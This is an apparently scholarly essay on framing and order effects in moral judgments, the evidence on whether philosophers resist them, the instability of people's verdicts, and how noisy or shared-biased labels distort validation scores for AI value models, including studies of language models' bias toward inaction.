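In the disease problem, the two groups' answers differed by 50 percentage points. Each person answered only one version, so the two percentages set limits on how many individuals would answer differently if they read the other wording, but don't give the exact number.

Suppose a share p of people say yes to the first wording and a share q say yes to the second. Each person belongs to one of four groups: those who would say yes to both wordings (share a), no to both (b), yes only to the first (c), or yes only to the second (d). Then p = a + c, q = a + d, and the share whose answer depends on the wording is c + d.

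Since p − q = c − d, the share of people who change their answer, c + d, must be at least |p − q|. It equals this minimum when everyone who changes moves in the same direction. Because c + d also equals p + q − 2a, and a cannot be negative, the share cannot exceed p + q. The same reasoning applied to people who say no gives a limit of 2 − p − q, so the maximum is the smaller of these two limits.

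For the disease problem, p is 72% and q is 22%. At least 50% of people would change their answer. At most 94% would, which would happen if 72% played safe only when they read about lives saved, 22% played safe only when they read about deaths, and the remaining 6% always gambled. The same calculation gives very different ranges for the trolley results:

| Judgment | One version | Other version | Share whose answer depends on the version |
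|---|---|---|---|
| Disease problem: favors the safe program | 72% | 22% | 50% to 94% |
| Switch case: diverting the trolley is acceptable | 94% | 78% | 16% to 28% |
| Loop case: diverting the trolley is not permissible | 56% | 34% | 22% to 90% |
| Footbridge case: pushing the man is acceptable | 46% | 48% | 2% to 94% |

The range for the switch case is narrow because nearly everyone approved in both orders, so few people could have changed their judgment. In the footbridge case, the averages were almost equal, and researchers have described it as immune to order effects. Comparing two groups cannot rule out the unlikely possibility that 46% of people would approve only in one order and a different 48% only in the other, which would produce the same averages.

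To find the share of people whose judgments change, researchers have to give both versions to the same people. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) did this for four types of moral framing effect in *Moral framing effects within subjects*. They argue that comparisons between groups cannot accurately show how far framing affects people, and conclude that their results strengthen the case that some moral judgments are unreliable. They also write that all earlier work on moral framing compared separate groups. This seems to be a mistake, since McDonald and colleagues, who include Sinnott-Armstrong, count 19 articles that tested the same people twice. The average effect in those articles was d = 0.67, which cannot be compared with 0.50 because it is calculated with a different standard deviation.

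Testing the same people on two wordings can hide a framing effect or exaggerate it. Participants who recognise the second version may repeat their first answer to look consistent, while others will change their answers for reasons unrelated to wording. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2022), participants rated six dilemmas twice, about a week apart, with only the characters' names changed, and 14% of ratings crossed from one side of the scale to the other. So if 25% of people in a study answer two wordings differently, researchers shouldn't attribute the whole 25% to the wording.

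### Does framing make moral judgments unreliable?

In 2008 the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong used framing effects to argue against moral intuitionism, the view that some moral judgments are justified without support from any other belief. If a person would call an act wrong under one description and permissible under an equivalent one, at least one of those judgments must be mistaken, even if nobody knows which. A way of forming beliefs that often produces such conflicts is unreliable. He concluded that because framing affects moral intuitions in many circumstances, we should not trust them in those circumstances without independent confirmation.

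Demaree-Cotton accepts that unreliable intuitions need confirmation, but denies that being subject to framing effects is enough to make them unreliable. Eyesight is sometimes wrong too, and we still trust it. She argues that reliability depends on how likely it is that the frame determined a particular judgment. She points out that Sinnott-Armstrong never estimated this likelihood, though he suggested that a 45% chance of error would be too high.

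Demaree-Cotton estimates how many people would have answered differently under another order or wording by subtracting one group's percentage from the other's. In an experiment by Haidt and Baron, a man selling a car lies about whether it comes from a year with a known defect. In one order, 88% of people thought it worse to lie to a friend than to a stranger, and in the opposite order 66% did. Demaree-Cotton infers that 22% of people would have changed their answer and 78% would not. Across 30 statistically significant effects, by her estimate, an average of about 80% would not have changed their answer, which she thinks is probably reliable enough for an intuition to have some initial justification.

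The philosopher Joshua May also defends ordinary moral judgment on the ground that framing changes too few verdicts to make it unreliable. McDonald and colleagues object, in a 2019 commentary and again in the meta-analysis, that Demaree-Cotton misuses comparisons between groups in her calculation. They are right that it doesn't give the chance that a random person's judgment depends on the frame. By the formula above, her 22% for the car seller is the minimum share of people whose judgment depends on the frame, and the true share could be as high as 46%. Her 80% average is therefore the maximum share of judgments that could have stayed the same, but she treats it as the expected share.

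The true share of people whose judgments change may be close to this minimum, though. It could be much higher only if many people moved against the trend, and it is hard to see why someone would choose the gamble when the outcomes are described as lives saved but the safe option when they are described as deaths. It is easier to imagine order effects moving people in both directions. After reading about pushing a man off a bridge, some people might condemn flipping the switch as similarly wrong, while others might find it mild by comparison.

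The share of people whose verdicts change with wording also differs from the share of judgments that are wrong. Suppose 20% of people would give different verdicts under two equally common wordings, and only one verdict is right. Each of those people is wrong under one wording and right under the other, so framing accounts for errors in 10% of all judgments. This helps Demaree-Cotton's case, since 10% is well below 45%. But the 80% whose verdicts stay the same aren't necessarily reliable, because they may be wrong under both wordings. Someone who approves of slavery however the question is worded, for example, has a stable but mistaken judgment.

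Demaree-Cotton also considers what happens when several frames act at once, as they might in ordinary life. If three independent frames each had a 20% chance of determining a judgment, the chance that at least one did would be about 49%. When she wrote, nobody had tested whether frames combine like this, and McDonald and colleagues still listed the question as open in 2021.

Her best argument is that most framing experiments use strange dilemmas in which the right answer is unclear, and research outside ethics suggests that framing has less effect on strongly held attitudes. The philosopher Russ Shafer-Landau has insisted that no change of wording would shake his belief that it is wrong to torture a child. This seems right, and it suggests that framing is unlikely to change verdicts on clear cases, such as running over a pedestrian, and more likely to change verdicts on contested ones.

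McDonald and colleagues answer that how much unreliability is tolerable depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A 10% error rate may be harmless in a survey about trolley problems but unacceptable in a decision about a patient's treatment. They still think that moral judgments can be justified if people support them with inference instead of relying on intuition alone.

Counting changed verdicts misses changes in how strongly people hold them. Andow (2016) discusses such changes in *Reliable but not home free?*, arguing that even reliable intuitions could cause trouble for philosophers. In Petrinovich and O'Neill's study, average agreement in the switch case fell from 2.9 to about 1.5 when the case came last, after the medical dilemmas, but it stayed positive. Most people might well still have judged the action permissible, but a philosopher who thought the case strongly supported a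 principle would have had much weaker evidence for it. Strength also matters for value models that return ratings, because a model trained to predict 2.9 would be wrong by 1.4 points about people who had just read the medical dilemmas.

### Stable but conflicting intuitions

In *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real*, Knobe (2025) disputes the assumption that framing effects show judgments to be unstable. Psychologists used to group framing with priming, in which a trivial feature of the surroundings, such as a dirty desk or a hot cup of coffee, supposedly changes how people think. Many priming results in social psychology have failed to replicate, while framing results have held up well. Knobe concludes that trivial details do not generally change moral judgments, and that framing effects need a different explanation.

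He proposes that people have several intuitions that contradict one another, each of which may be perfectly stable. In the disease problem, the safe program seems right to him under the first description, the gamble seems right under the second, and it also seems that the right answer cannot differ between them. He has all three intuitions at once, and knowing that they conflict does not remove any of them. He compares this to a visual illusion that persists after a person learns it is an illusion.

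This account fits the disease problem well, since many people are drawn to both answers when they see the descriptions side by side, but it fits order effects less well. Someone who approves of flipping the switch but would have condemned it after reading the footbridge case doesn't obviously have two stable intuitions about the switch. *Moral preference reversals* favors nearly the opposite view, that people at least sometimes construct a moral judgment on the spot to suit the task. Each account could be true of different cases.

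Knobe's account would make the problem harder to detect for someone building a validation set. If framed judgments are stable and contradictory, each wording will produce the same majority every time, and each label will look well supported. Asking more people or asking again would not expose the problem, as it would if the judgments were merely unstable and the answers varied. Suppose the set included both versions of the disease problem, labeled "choose the safe program" and "choose the gamble". A model that gave the same answer to both would match only one label, so it would score lower than a model that contradicted itself to match both.

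## Are professional philosophers a more reliable source of verdicts?

Few of the people in those experiments had studied ethics. Many philosophers think this matters a great deal, because they expect trained philosophers to notice when order or wording is influencing their verdicts. Their reply, the expertise defence, accepts that irrelevant features of a case often sway lay people, but holds that philosophers are much less susceptible and that their verdicts can therefore still serve as evidence in ethics. If this is right, hiring philosophers to label the cases could keep much of this bias out of a validation set.

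### Why training might help

Defenders of philosophers' moral expertise often compare ethics with mathematics. Ordinary people have unreliable intuitions about infinite series, but nobody trusts mathematicians less because of it. Peter Singer argued in 1972 that a moral philosopher can have similar expertise because she knows the concepts and arguments and has time to gather information and think about it. Others have suggested that philosophers are practised at spotting ambiguities in a described case and at telling which details matter. *An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise* surveyed 4,087 philosophers in 96 countries and found that the vast majority believe in moral expertise and think philosophical training contributes to it.

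Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) point out in *Moral intuitions* that the defence requires philosophers' intuitions to differ from other people's and to be better, in the sense that irrelevant factors influence them less. Having a doctorate doesn't guarantee either. People usually become experts by getting accurate feedback. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained, but a philosopher who misjudges the footbridge case never finds out. Schmittat and Burgmer (2020) argue in *Lay Beliefs in Moral Expertise* that moral expertise is unlikely to develop to a high standard without such feedback. Philosophers do get feedback on their arguments, because colleagues point out contradictions and vague terms. Training might therefore improve how they reason about a verdict without improving the verdict they start from.

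### The 2012 study of order effects

Schwitzgebel and Cushman's *Expertise in Moral Reasoning* (2012) was an early test of the defence. In-Mind's *Never fear, a moral expert is here* reports that 324 philosophers, 753 other academics and 1,389 people outside academia judged 17 dilemmas in varying orders. Some were trolley-type cases. Others concerned moral luck (a drunk driver who hits a tree and one who hits a girl) or the difference between acting and failing to act (snatching a drowning man's life vest and not offering him one).

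For each pair of cases, the researchers counted how many people gave both the same rating. People who read about pushing a man into the path of a runaway boxcar before they read about flipping a switch were more likely to rate the two acts alike. The size of this effect was similar in every group:

| Group | Rated both acts the same when the switch came first | Rated both acts the same when the push came first |
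|---|---|---|
| People outside academia | 53% | 68% |
| Academics in other fields | 55% | 71% |
| Philosophers | 54% | 73% |
| Philosophers with a PhD and a competence in ethics | 50% | 75% |

Later in the questionnaire, participants considered the doctrine of double effect, which dates back at least to Thomas Aquinas. It holds that harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than causing the same harm as a foreseen side effect. In the footbridge case, the man's body stops the trolley, so harming him is the means of saving the five. In the switch case, the five would survive even if the side track were empty, so the death there is a side effect. Many philosophers have used the doctrine to explain why flipping the switch may be permissible when pushing the man is not.

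Among philosophers, 62% of those who saw the switch case before the push endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who saw the push first. The gap was larger when the order of the moral luck cases had the same effect. Endorsement was 70% when both orders encouraged philosophers to draw distinctions and 28% when both discouraged it. Among ethicists with PhDs, the figures were 62% and 29%.

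Non-philosophers' views of the doctrine did not shift in this way, perhaps because many of them did not see how it applied to the cases. Schwitzgebel and Cushman suspected that some philosophers were choosing principles to fit verdicts that the order of the cases had already influenced. If so, an expert's principles would do little to correct her unstable intuitions.

### The 2015 study

Schwitzgebel and Cushman then tried to make the effects go away. *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015) reports a study of 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them PhDs, and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. The researchers recruited them by writing to departments they had not contacted for the earlier study.

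All participants read a Switch case with a runaway boxcar instead of a trolley. Half also read a Push case, in which the person pushed is a hiker with a heavy backpack. The other half read a Drop case, in which someone pulls a lever that drops a person into the boxcar's path. Push and Drop both involve using a person as a means, but only Push involves physical contact. Participants rated each act from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad), with 4 as neutral.

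The researchers asked half of the participants to reflect, and made them wait at least 15 seconds after reading each case before answering. They told these participants to think of arguments on both sides, and to consider how they might respond to variants of the case or to other ways of describing it. This practically warned them about the effects under study. They took the request seriously, typically spending 98 seconds on the first case, compared with 49 for the other participants.

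Order still affected the ratings. Across all participants, the average rating of Switch went from 3.2 (slightly good) when it came first to 4.2 (slightly bad) when it came second. The average ratings of Push and Drop changed by half a point or less. When Switch came first, 24% of people gave Push and Switch the same rating, and when it came second, 45% did. For Drop and Switch, the figures were 46% and 70%.

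The order effect was not significantly smaller among philosophers than among other academics, and the sample was large enough that the researchers would very probably have detected even a fairly small difference. The slight trend in philosophers' favor could easily be chance. Reflection changed people's answers (39% of those who reflected rated the two acts alike, compared with 54% of the rest), but it did not reduce the influence of order.

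Wording had an even larger effect. Participants read two problems modeled on the disease problem, one about a disease expected to kill 800 people and one about a nuclear meltdown expected to kill 600. One problem described the outcomes as people saved and the other as people who would die. On the first problem they saw, 79% of philosophers chose the gamble under the "die" wording and 32% under the "saved" wording. For other academics, the figures were 83% and 43%. A majority vote among philosophers would produce opposite labels for the same choice, depending on the wording. By the calculation in the previous section, the wording determined the answers of between 47% and 89% of the philosophers.

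More specific expertise did not help either. About three quarters of the philosophers already knew the trolley problem and the doctrine of double effect, 40% said they had held a stable opinion on them, and 20% claimed expertise. None of these groups showed smaller order effects. Among professors who specialised in ethics, 26% rated the two trolley cases alike when Switch came first and 56% when it came second, compared with 42% and 52% of the other philosophers.

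The 30-point shift among ethicists is evidence against the idea that they are nearly immune. The estimate is imprecise because only 99 ethicists contributed to that comparison, and the true shift could plausibly be anything from about 12 points to 48. The difference from other philosophers was not statistically significant, so the result does not show that ethicists are more easily swayed than their colleagues.

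One of the most striking findings from 2012, that the order of trolley cases affected whether philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect, failed to replicate. In the new study, 59% endorsed it when Switch came first and 62% when Push or Drop came first. Schwitzgebel and Cushman suggest that the earlier effect may have depended on details such as the moral luck cases, which the new questionnaire left out. Only 66 philosophers answered under conditions close to the original ones, too few to settle the matter.

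The evidence that order changes philosophers' principles is considerably weaker than the evidence that it changes their verdicts on cases. Of the philosophers who read Drop, 32% said that harming someone face to face was morally better than doing so less personally, compared with 22% of those who read Push.

### Biases that philosophers may resist

Tobia and colleagues tested another irrelevant factor, whether the person acting in a case is "you" or someone else. Psychologists call a difference between these judgments actor-observer bias. In one case, from the philosopher Bernard Williams, a botanist named Jim arrives in a South American town where soldiers are about to execute twenty people. The captain offers to free the other nineteen if Jim shoots one.

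Of the 62 philosophers in this experiment, 9% of those who read about Jim thought he was obliged to shoot, while 36% of those who read the "you" version thought they would be. Undergraduates showed the reverse pattern, with 53% saying Jim was obliged to shoot and 19% saying they would be. In a switch case, 89% of philosophers thought it permissible for "you" to throw the switch and 64% thought it permissible for "John", roughly the opposite of what earlier researchers had found among undergraduates. Tobia and colleagues conclude that philosophers' intuitions differ from undergraduates' but are still biased.

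These results now look doubtful. The switch experiment included only 49 philosophers, and if one fewer had fitted the pattern, the difference would have missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. FORRT's *The Actor–Observer Bias and Moral Intuitions*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records that a 2018 attempt to repeat the undergraduate experiment failed. Another study by Tobia and Stich, with Gretchen Chapman, again reported the bias in philosophers, but a larger test by other researchers did not find it in either group.

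That test, which Horvath and Wiegmann describe in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, covered five biases. They registered their plans in advance and compared moral philosophers with lay people on five scenarios, each worded to raise or lower agreement with a moral claim. In the Focus scenario, Carl can make loud noises to divert a shark from five swimmers, but the shark will then kill a fisherman. Participants read that Carl should make the noises, followed by either "which will result in the five swimmers being saved" or a statement that the fisherman will be killed as a result.

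The Prospect scenario was a version of the disease problem. Perspective tested actor-observer bias, Accounting tested how people mentally group gains and losses, and Decoy tested whether an irrelevant extra option changed their answers. Across all five scenarios, wording affected philosophers as well as lay people. The overall effect was larger in lay people, but the difference was not statistically significant.

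Philosophers did better on some scenarios. The change from saving to killing in the shark case significantly affected lay people but not philosophers. The wording of Prospect significantly affected both groups. A 2020 draft of the study, Wiegmann and Horvath's *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgements*, describes philosophers as less biased on these two scenarios and finds no significant difference between the groups on the other three. Accounting and Decoy also affected philosophers under a looser statistical test.

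When Schwitzgebel asked whether the researchers had corrected for making several comparisons at once, Wiegmann replied that the philosophers' advantage on Prospect would remain significant after a correction, but their advantage in the shark case would not. He would still bet on the shark result replicating. The Prospect result is puzzling because in 2015 the gap between the two wordings was, if anything, larger for philosophers than for other academics (47 points against 40). The comparison groups and materials differed, so both results could be right.

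Horvath and Wiegmann sensibly conclude that nobody can predict, without empirical testing, which biases philosophers will resist. They also report that later studies have confirmed the order effects in moral philosophers. A defender of philosophical expertise would thus have to make the case one bias at a time, and someone collecting labels from philosophers would have to test them before trusting their verdicts.

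### Were the experiments a fair test?

Several philosophers think the experiments measure the wrong thing. In *How not to test for philosophical expertise*, Rini argues that philosophers and lay people were performing different tasks. A lay person meets the trolley problem for the first time and has to form a judgment. A philosopher has probably taught the case for years, so she could report the view she already holds, and the order of the questions should not affect her memory of it. The fact that order did affect some philosophers therefore needs explaining.

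Rini considers four possibilities. Some participants may not have known the cases, or may have skimmed them without recognising them. Some may never have settled on a view, and answered only because the survey required it. Others may have views that change from one occasion to the next. She argues that only the last possibility could threaten the expertise defence, and only if the philosophers wrongly believed that their views were stable. A philosopher who knows that she wavers about the footbridge case would not count her latest reaction as a considered judgment or build a theory on it.

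In a *Comment* on Rini's paper, Buckwalter objects that she offers no evidence that philosophers answer from memory. Many of the cases in the 2012 study were new to them, so they had no verdicts on those cases to remember. In one, a firefighter can save five children from a burning orphanage only by smashing a window, which will knock a toddler in a crib to his death. A philosopher might recognise the structure of the case and apply an old view to it, but would still have to judge whether that view fits, and the previous case could influence this judgment.

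Buckwalter's other reply is more convincing. In the 2015 study, the order effect was no smaller among philosophers who were familiar with the trolley problem or who reported a stable opinion. Rini could still answer that "stable" is vague and that few professionals like to call their own opinions unstable. She proposes a better test, in which researchers would ask the same philosophers about the same cases on two occasions, let them answer "no settled view", and check whether those who claim stability give the same verdicts both times. Until someone runs this test, the evidence suggests, but does not prove, that philosophers cannot reliably tell which of their verdicts are stable.

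She is also right that the experiments are compatible with most philosophers having stable views. Her figures for how many were affected are 25% to 27% for actor-observer bias and 42% for the doctrine of double effect. These are minimums, because they come from the same subtraction as Demaree-Cotton's, but a majority could still have given the same answer either way. A dataset builder would have difficulty finding out who these philosophers are.

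Some of the supposed biases may be rational. Philosophers, like lay people, may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200". Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that this reading should affect answers equally wherever the problem appears in the survey. Instead, answers to the second problem moved towards the answers people typically gave under the first problem's wording. Some participants may have noticed that the problems were alike and repeated their choice to be consistent, in which case the first wording determined both answers.

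A similar defence of the actor-observer results is that philosophers might trust their own motives more than Jim's. Tobia and colleagues answer that defenders would have to show both that philosophers believe their own motives are more trustworthy and that this belief is true, and other research suggests that ethicists behave no better than their colleagues. In the shark case, lay people might take "the fisherman being killed" as a hint that Carl wants him dead. Horvath replies that nothing in the story suggests this, so lay people who read it that way have misunderstood the case and philosophers would still have an advantage. This seems right, and it suggests that philosophers may be good at judging the case as written.

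A deeper limitation is that philosophers could be as easily swayed by wording as lay people and still be right more often. Suppose wording decides 20% of the answers in both groups, and half of those answers are right. If philosophers get 90% of their other answers right and lay people get 70%, philosophers will be right 82% of the time overall and lay people 66%. An experiment that measured only the effect of wording would find no difference between them.

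In *Philosophical Expertise Put to the Test*, Schindler and Saint-Germier (2022) distinguish the claim that experts are immune to such effects from a claim about "informed experts". *Philosophical expertise under the microscope* (2020) argues that the defence can be partly vindicated if its defenders are more precise about the practices that make up philosophical inquiry.

Tobia and colleagues accept that philosophers could be more reliable in this way, but ask for evidence. Gathering it raises the problem Kim and colleagues described for experts, since nobody can count the right answers without an independent way of finding them. The experiments therefore undermine one reason for preferring philosophers' verdicts, but leave open whether those verdicts are better than other people's.

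### Survey answers and published views

Philosophers normally spend more than a minute on the answers they build theories on. A published view about the footbridge case may follow months of work, replies from referees and a search for counterexamples. Rini points out that even if philosophers' intuitions are as fallible as everyone else's, philosophers could still make better use of them by discarding the doubtful ones and checking the rest against one another. Schwitzgebel and Cushman themselves would not expect Judith Jarvis Thomson, who wrote some of the most influential papers on the trolley problem, to change her rating because two questions were asked in a different order. They add that if any level of expertise does protect against this effect, they have not found evidence of it.

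Published views are likely to be more stable, but stability can come from commitment to a theory. A utilitarian may approve of pushing the man because her theory requires it, and she will probably say the same next year. Rawls would have excluded her verdict because she reached it by applying a principle. A validation set that used it as a label would partly test whether a value model agrees with utilitarianism. A set drawn from her opponents' published views would favor a different model, and the engineers would have no neutral reason to choose between the two sets.

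Philosophers have also published far too few verdicts to fill a large dataset. They have written at length about trolleys and organ transplants, but hardly at all about everyday questions such as whether a particular man should have told his sister about a loan. The engineers would have to ask for new verdicts, and philosophers working through a long list would be in much the same position as the people in these surveys. In the 2015 reflection condition, the median time ranged from 59 to 98 seconds a case. At that pace, labeling the 130,000 examples in ETHICS once would take roughly 2,100 to 3,500 hours. Asking for a written argument with each verdict would take many times longer, so this is realistic only for a small set of cases.

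### What philosophers could add to a set of verdicts

In a small validation set, philosophers might be most useful for what they write besides the verdict. They wouldn't need better intuitions than anyone else to do this. They could point out that a scenario omits a fact the answer depends on, or that two cases with different labels seem to have no morally relevant difference. They could also give reasons that other people can check. Some AI researchers already have philosophers write the criteria for grading a model's reasoning.

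Philosophers could also help show which cases are disputed, if they aren't forced to choose. In the survey of philosophers that Rini cites, only 48% simply accepted switching or not switching in the trolley case. The others leaned towards an answer or gave another response, such as that there was no fact of the matter. A forced choice would have turned all of these into labels that looked confident. If a panel of philosophers splits 60 to 40 on a case where crowdworkers agree, that is a good reason to re-examine the case, though it doesn't show that the crowdworkers are wrong.

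The best evidence is that the order and wording of cases affect philosophers too, so both would still need to be varied if philosophers were hired. Hiring them could also narrow the range of views in the set. Nearly all the participants in the 2015 study were American, and philosophers who have read the same books and taught the same examples may agree because of that shared background. If ten ethicists all read the push case first, they might unanimously condemn flipping the switch, and the engineers would see the unanimous label but not the possible effect of the order.

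## What do unstable and biased verdicts do to a model's score?

People sometimes reverse a moral verdict when they see an identically worded case a few days later. Most datasets record one answer per person, so they don't show which answers would change on another day. To find out, researchers have to ask the same people the same questions repeatedly.

### How often people change their verdicts

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani et al., 2024) asked people which of two patients should get the only available kidney. Participants made 60 choices in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the choices appeared in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of their details shuffled to make the repeats harder to recognise.

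Three of the repeated choices were meant to be easy. In one, patient A would gain 20 years of life, had two elderly dependents and had waited five years, while patient B would gain five years, had no dependents and had waited three. Nearly everyone chose A, and in the easy cases at least 99% of answers matched the person's usual choice. In the four cases that divided people, between 10% and 14% of answers went against the person's usual choice, though the abstract gives the range as 10–18%. The two studies were small, with 19 and 52 participants, and only five of the 52 gave the same answer every time a case was repeated.

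Two answers from one person conflict more often than these percentages suggest, because each unusual answer conflicts with all the usual ones. In the case where answers were most evenly split, two randomly chosen answers from the same person would differ about 20% of the time.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar study with 404 people who completed three to five sessions. On average, participants changed their answer to a repeated case 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the case. They were most consistent when seven of the patients' eight listed features favored one patient and one favored the other.

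Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main cause. In Boerstler and colleagues' most closely divided case, people averaged 13.7 seconds on answers that went against their usual choice and 9.1 seconds on the others. Both studies also estimated how much weight each participant gave each feature, and found that answers changed more often when those weights put the two patients nearly level. Boerstler and colleagues point out that some participants may have been indifferent. Someone who is fine with either patient can pick A one day and B another without changing her mind, but a forced-choice test counts this as a reversal.

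People might also change their verdicts because they have thought of a good reason. In their study of trolley-like dilemmas, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found that 14% of ratings changed sides within about a week. They tested whether reasoning explained the changes by asking the same people a third time. Those who had reversed a verdict were much more likely to reverse it again, which would be surprising if they had found a convincing argument. Only about 19% of the reversals came from people who said that thinking or discussion had changed their minds. Such self-reports are fallible, but together the two results suggest that most of the changes were not reasoned.

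*On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020) found that people's answers to trolley-like dilemmas were about as stable as their answers to the general moral statements in each of two widely used questionnaires.

Some changes in people's answers may still be improvements. Many of the more consistent participants in Keswani and colleagues' study relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been working out what mattered to them, which would make their later answers better, or they may have been getting tired, and then an engineer should prefer the early ones. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right, and that researchers need to ask people for their reasons.

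Unstable answers also make people harder to predict. When Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate statistical model to each session, two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of all possible choices, while models of different people agreed on about 74%. Participants' inconsistency doesn't explain all of the disagreement, since models fitted to answers from a perfectly consistent rule agreed on only about 88%. Keswani and colleagues trained neural networks on individual participants' answers and tested them on held-out answers. The error rate was about 16 percentage points higher for the least stable participants than for the most stable. The gap was 5 points for GPT-2, an older language model they trained on everyone's answers together.

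A model can have a higher error rate even if it has learned a person's values well, because the held-back answers it is tested on are unstable too. If 15% of someone's answers go against her usual choice, a model that always predicts her usual choice will score only 85%.

### How wrong labels change a score

The same reasoning applies to any set of yes-or-no verdicts. Suppose that each case has one right verdict, that the model gives it with probability *a*, and that the label records it with probability *r*. Suppose also that the model's errors are independent of the labels' errors. The model matches the label if both are right, which has probability *ar*, or if both are wrong, which has probability (1 − *a*)(1 − *r*). Two wrong verdicts always match because there are only two possible answers. So:

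expected agreement = *ar* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *r*)

If 80% of the labels are right, a perfect model scores 80%. A model that is right 90% of the time scores 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 74%. The bad labels lower both scores and reduce the difference between them from 10 points to 6.

The formula can be rewritten as (1 − *r*) + *a*(2*r* − 1), so each extra point of accuracy adds 2*r* − 1 points to the score. As long as more than half the labels are right, the better model still has the higher expected score. But the gap between two models is smaller than it would be if every label were right, so engineers need more cases to detect it. With *r* at 0.8, they need nearly three times as many (1 divided by 0.6²) for the same confidence. If only half the labels are right, every model has an expected score of 50%.

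Studies that repeat questions don't measure *r*, but they put an upper limit on it. If a case has a single right answer, one verdict in each conflicting pair must be wrong, as with changes of wording. A reversal rate of 14% therefore means that *r* is at most 93%.

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. If *q* is the share of cases on which the model and the label are both wrong, the expected agreement is *a* + *r* − 1 + 2*q*, whether or not the errors are independent. With *a* and *r* held fixed, each extra percentage point of shared error raises the score by two points. The results can be perverse:

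| Model | How often it is right | Score when 80% of labels are right |
|---|---|---|
| Makes no errors | 100% | 80% |
| Makes errors independent of the labels' errors | 90% | 74% |
| Copies half of the labels' errors and makes no others | 90% | 90% |
| Copies all of the labels' errors and makes no others | 80% | 100% |

The model that is right least often gets the highest score and beats the perfect model by 20 points. Engineers who used these labels as a validation set would choose it, and the more models they compared, the more likely they would be to include one like it.

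Errors can also coincide without copying, because some cases are hard for everyone. Suppose the model and the labels are always right on half the cases, while on the other half the model is right 80% of the time and the labels 60%. Overall, the model is right 90% of the time and the labels 80%, as in the second row of the table. Yet the model scores 78% instead of 74%, even if the errors are independent within each half. The perfect model would still score higher, so this kind of overlap is much less harmful than copying.

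### Label noise and shared bias

To copy an error in a label it has never seen, a model must predict the error. It cannot predict label noise, meaning errors that vary at random from case to case or person to person. If a tired worker clicks the wrong button, nothing in the description of the case indicates the mistake. A model could reproduce it only by luck or because the label had leaked into its training data.

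Shared bias is an error that most judges make in the same direction. Unlike instability, it often follows a pattern that a model could learn. Cushman and Greene found that people often decide on reflection that physical force is morally irrelevant. If that later judgment is right, a value model could learn people's earlier mistake from training cases that involve force and score higher by repeating it on the validation cases.

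Asking several people about each case and taking the majority verdict works well against noise. If five judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 94% of the time. The perfect model's score then rises from 80% to 94%, and the 90%-accurate model's score rises from 74% to 85%.

Now suppose the judges are right 95% of the time on 80 of 100 cases, but share a bias that makes them right only 20% of the time on the other 20. Each judge is still right 80% of the time overall. A majority of five would almost always be right on the first 80 cases, but it would be wrong on about 19 of the other 20. Only 81% of the labels would be right, compared with 80% for a single judge. Hiring hundreds of judges wouldn't help, because the majority would be right on all of the first 80 cases and wrong on all of the other 20.

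High agreement among judges is therefore weak evidence that a label is right. Hendrycks and colleagues kept a short scenario in ETHICS if four of five judges agreed on it. In this example, that rule would keep each of the 20 biased cases with the wrong label about 74% of the time. Repeating the question wouldn't expose the bias either, so researchers need another method, such as changing a detail that shouldn't matter and checking whether the majority verdict changes.

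### Do language models share people's biases?

There are several reasons to expect a value model to share the biases of the verdicts it is tested on. Engineers usually split one collection of verdicts into training and validation sets, so a bias in the crowd that supplied the verdicts will appear in both. Most value models are also built on language models trained on a vast amount of human writing. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) explain in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* that these models tend to reproduce the patterns that recur most often in their training text. If people usually write about a harmful act with more outrage than about an equally harmful failure to act, a model will probably learn to do the same. Finally, companies often train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, and raters may prefer answers that share their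 own biases.

There is strong evidence that models are biased, but only some of their biases resemble people's. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) found that models favored doing nothing more strongly than people did. Its first experiment gave 13 moral dilemmas to four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, and to 285 Americans, according to *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025). The models also tended to answer "no" even when the researchers reworded the question to reverse what "no" meant, a bias that people did not show.

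A preference for inaction and a tendency to say "no" would affect an agreement score differently. Psychologists have long found that people also prefer inaction, tending to judge a harmful act more harshly than an equally harmful omission. A model with the same preference would match the labels wherever most people chose inaction, and would lose points only where its preference was stronger than theirs. A tendency to say "no" would mostly lower a model's score if the labels had no such tendency and "no" was the accepted answer about half the time.

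Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, tested the preference for inaction with 218 pairs of scenarios. In one pair, a driver has hit a deer, which is now suffering. In the first version, a friend will kill it painlessly if the driver asks, and in the second, the friend will kill it unless the driver stops them. A model that answers "no" to both "will you ask?" and "will you stop your friend?" leaves the deer to suffer in the first version and lets it die in the second. Eight models answered "no" to both questions in 6% to 55% of the pairs. In each of the three model families where the researchers compared sizes, the larger model did this less often. Gemini 2.0 Flash did it least often, but it made the opposite mistake in 23% of pairs, choosing to act both times.

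These scenarios were unusually difficult. The researchers selected them because a language model gave conflicting answers when prompted to reason from different ethical theories. In a random sample of all the scenarios they prepared, the models chose inaction twice about 17% of the time on average, compared with 30% in the selected ones. Choosing inaction twice also may not always be a mistake. The driver might reasonably leave the decision to a friend who knows more about deer, and many philosophers think that doing harm is worse than allowing it. If human judges and a model both prefer inaction, whether the model deserves the points depends on whether that preference is justified.

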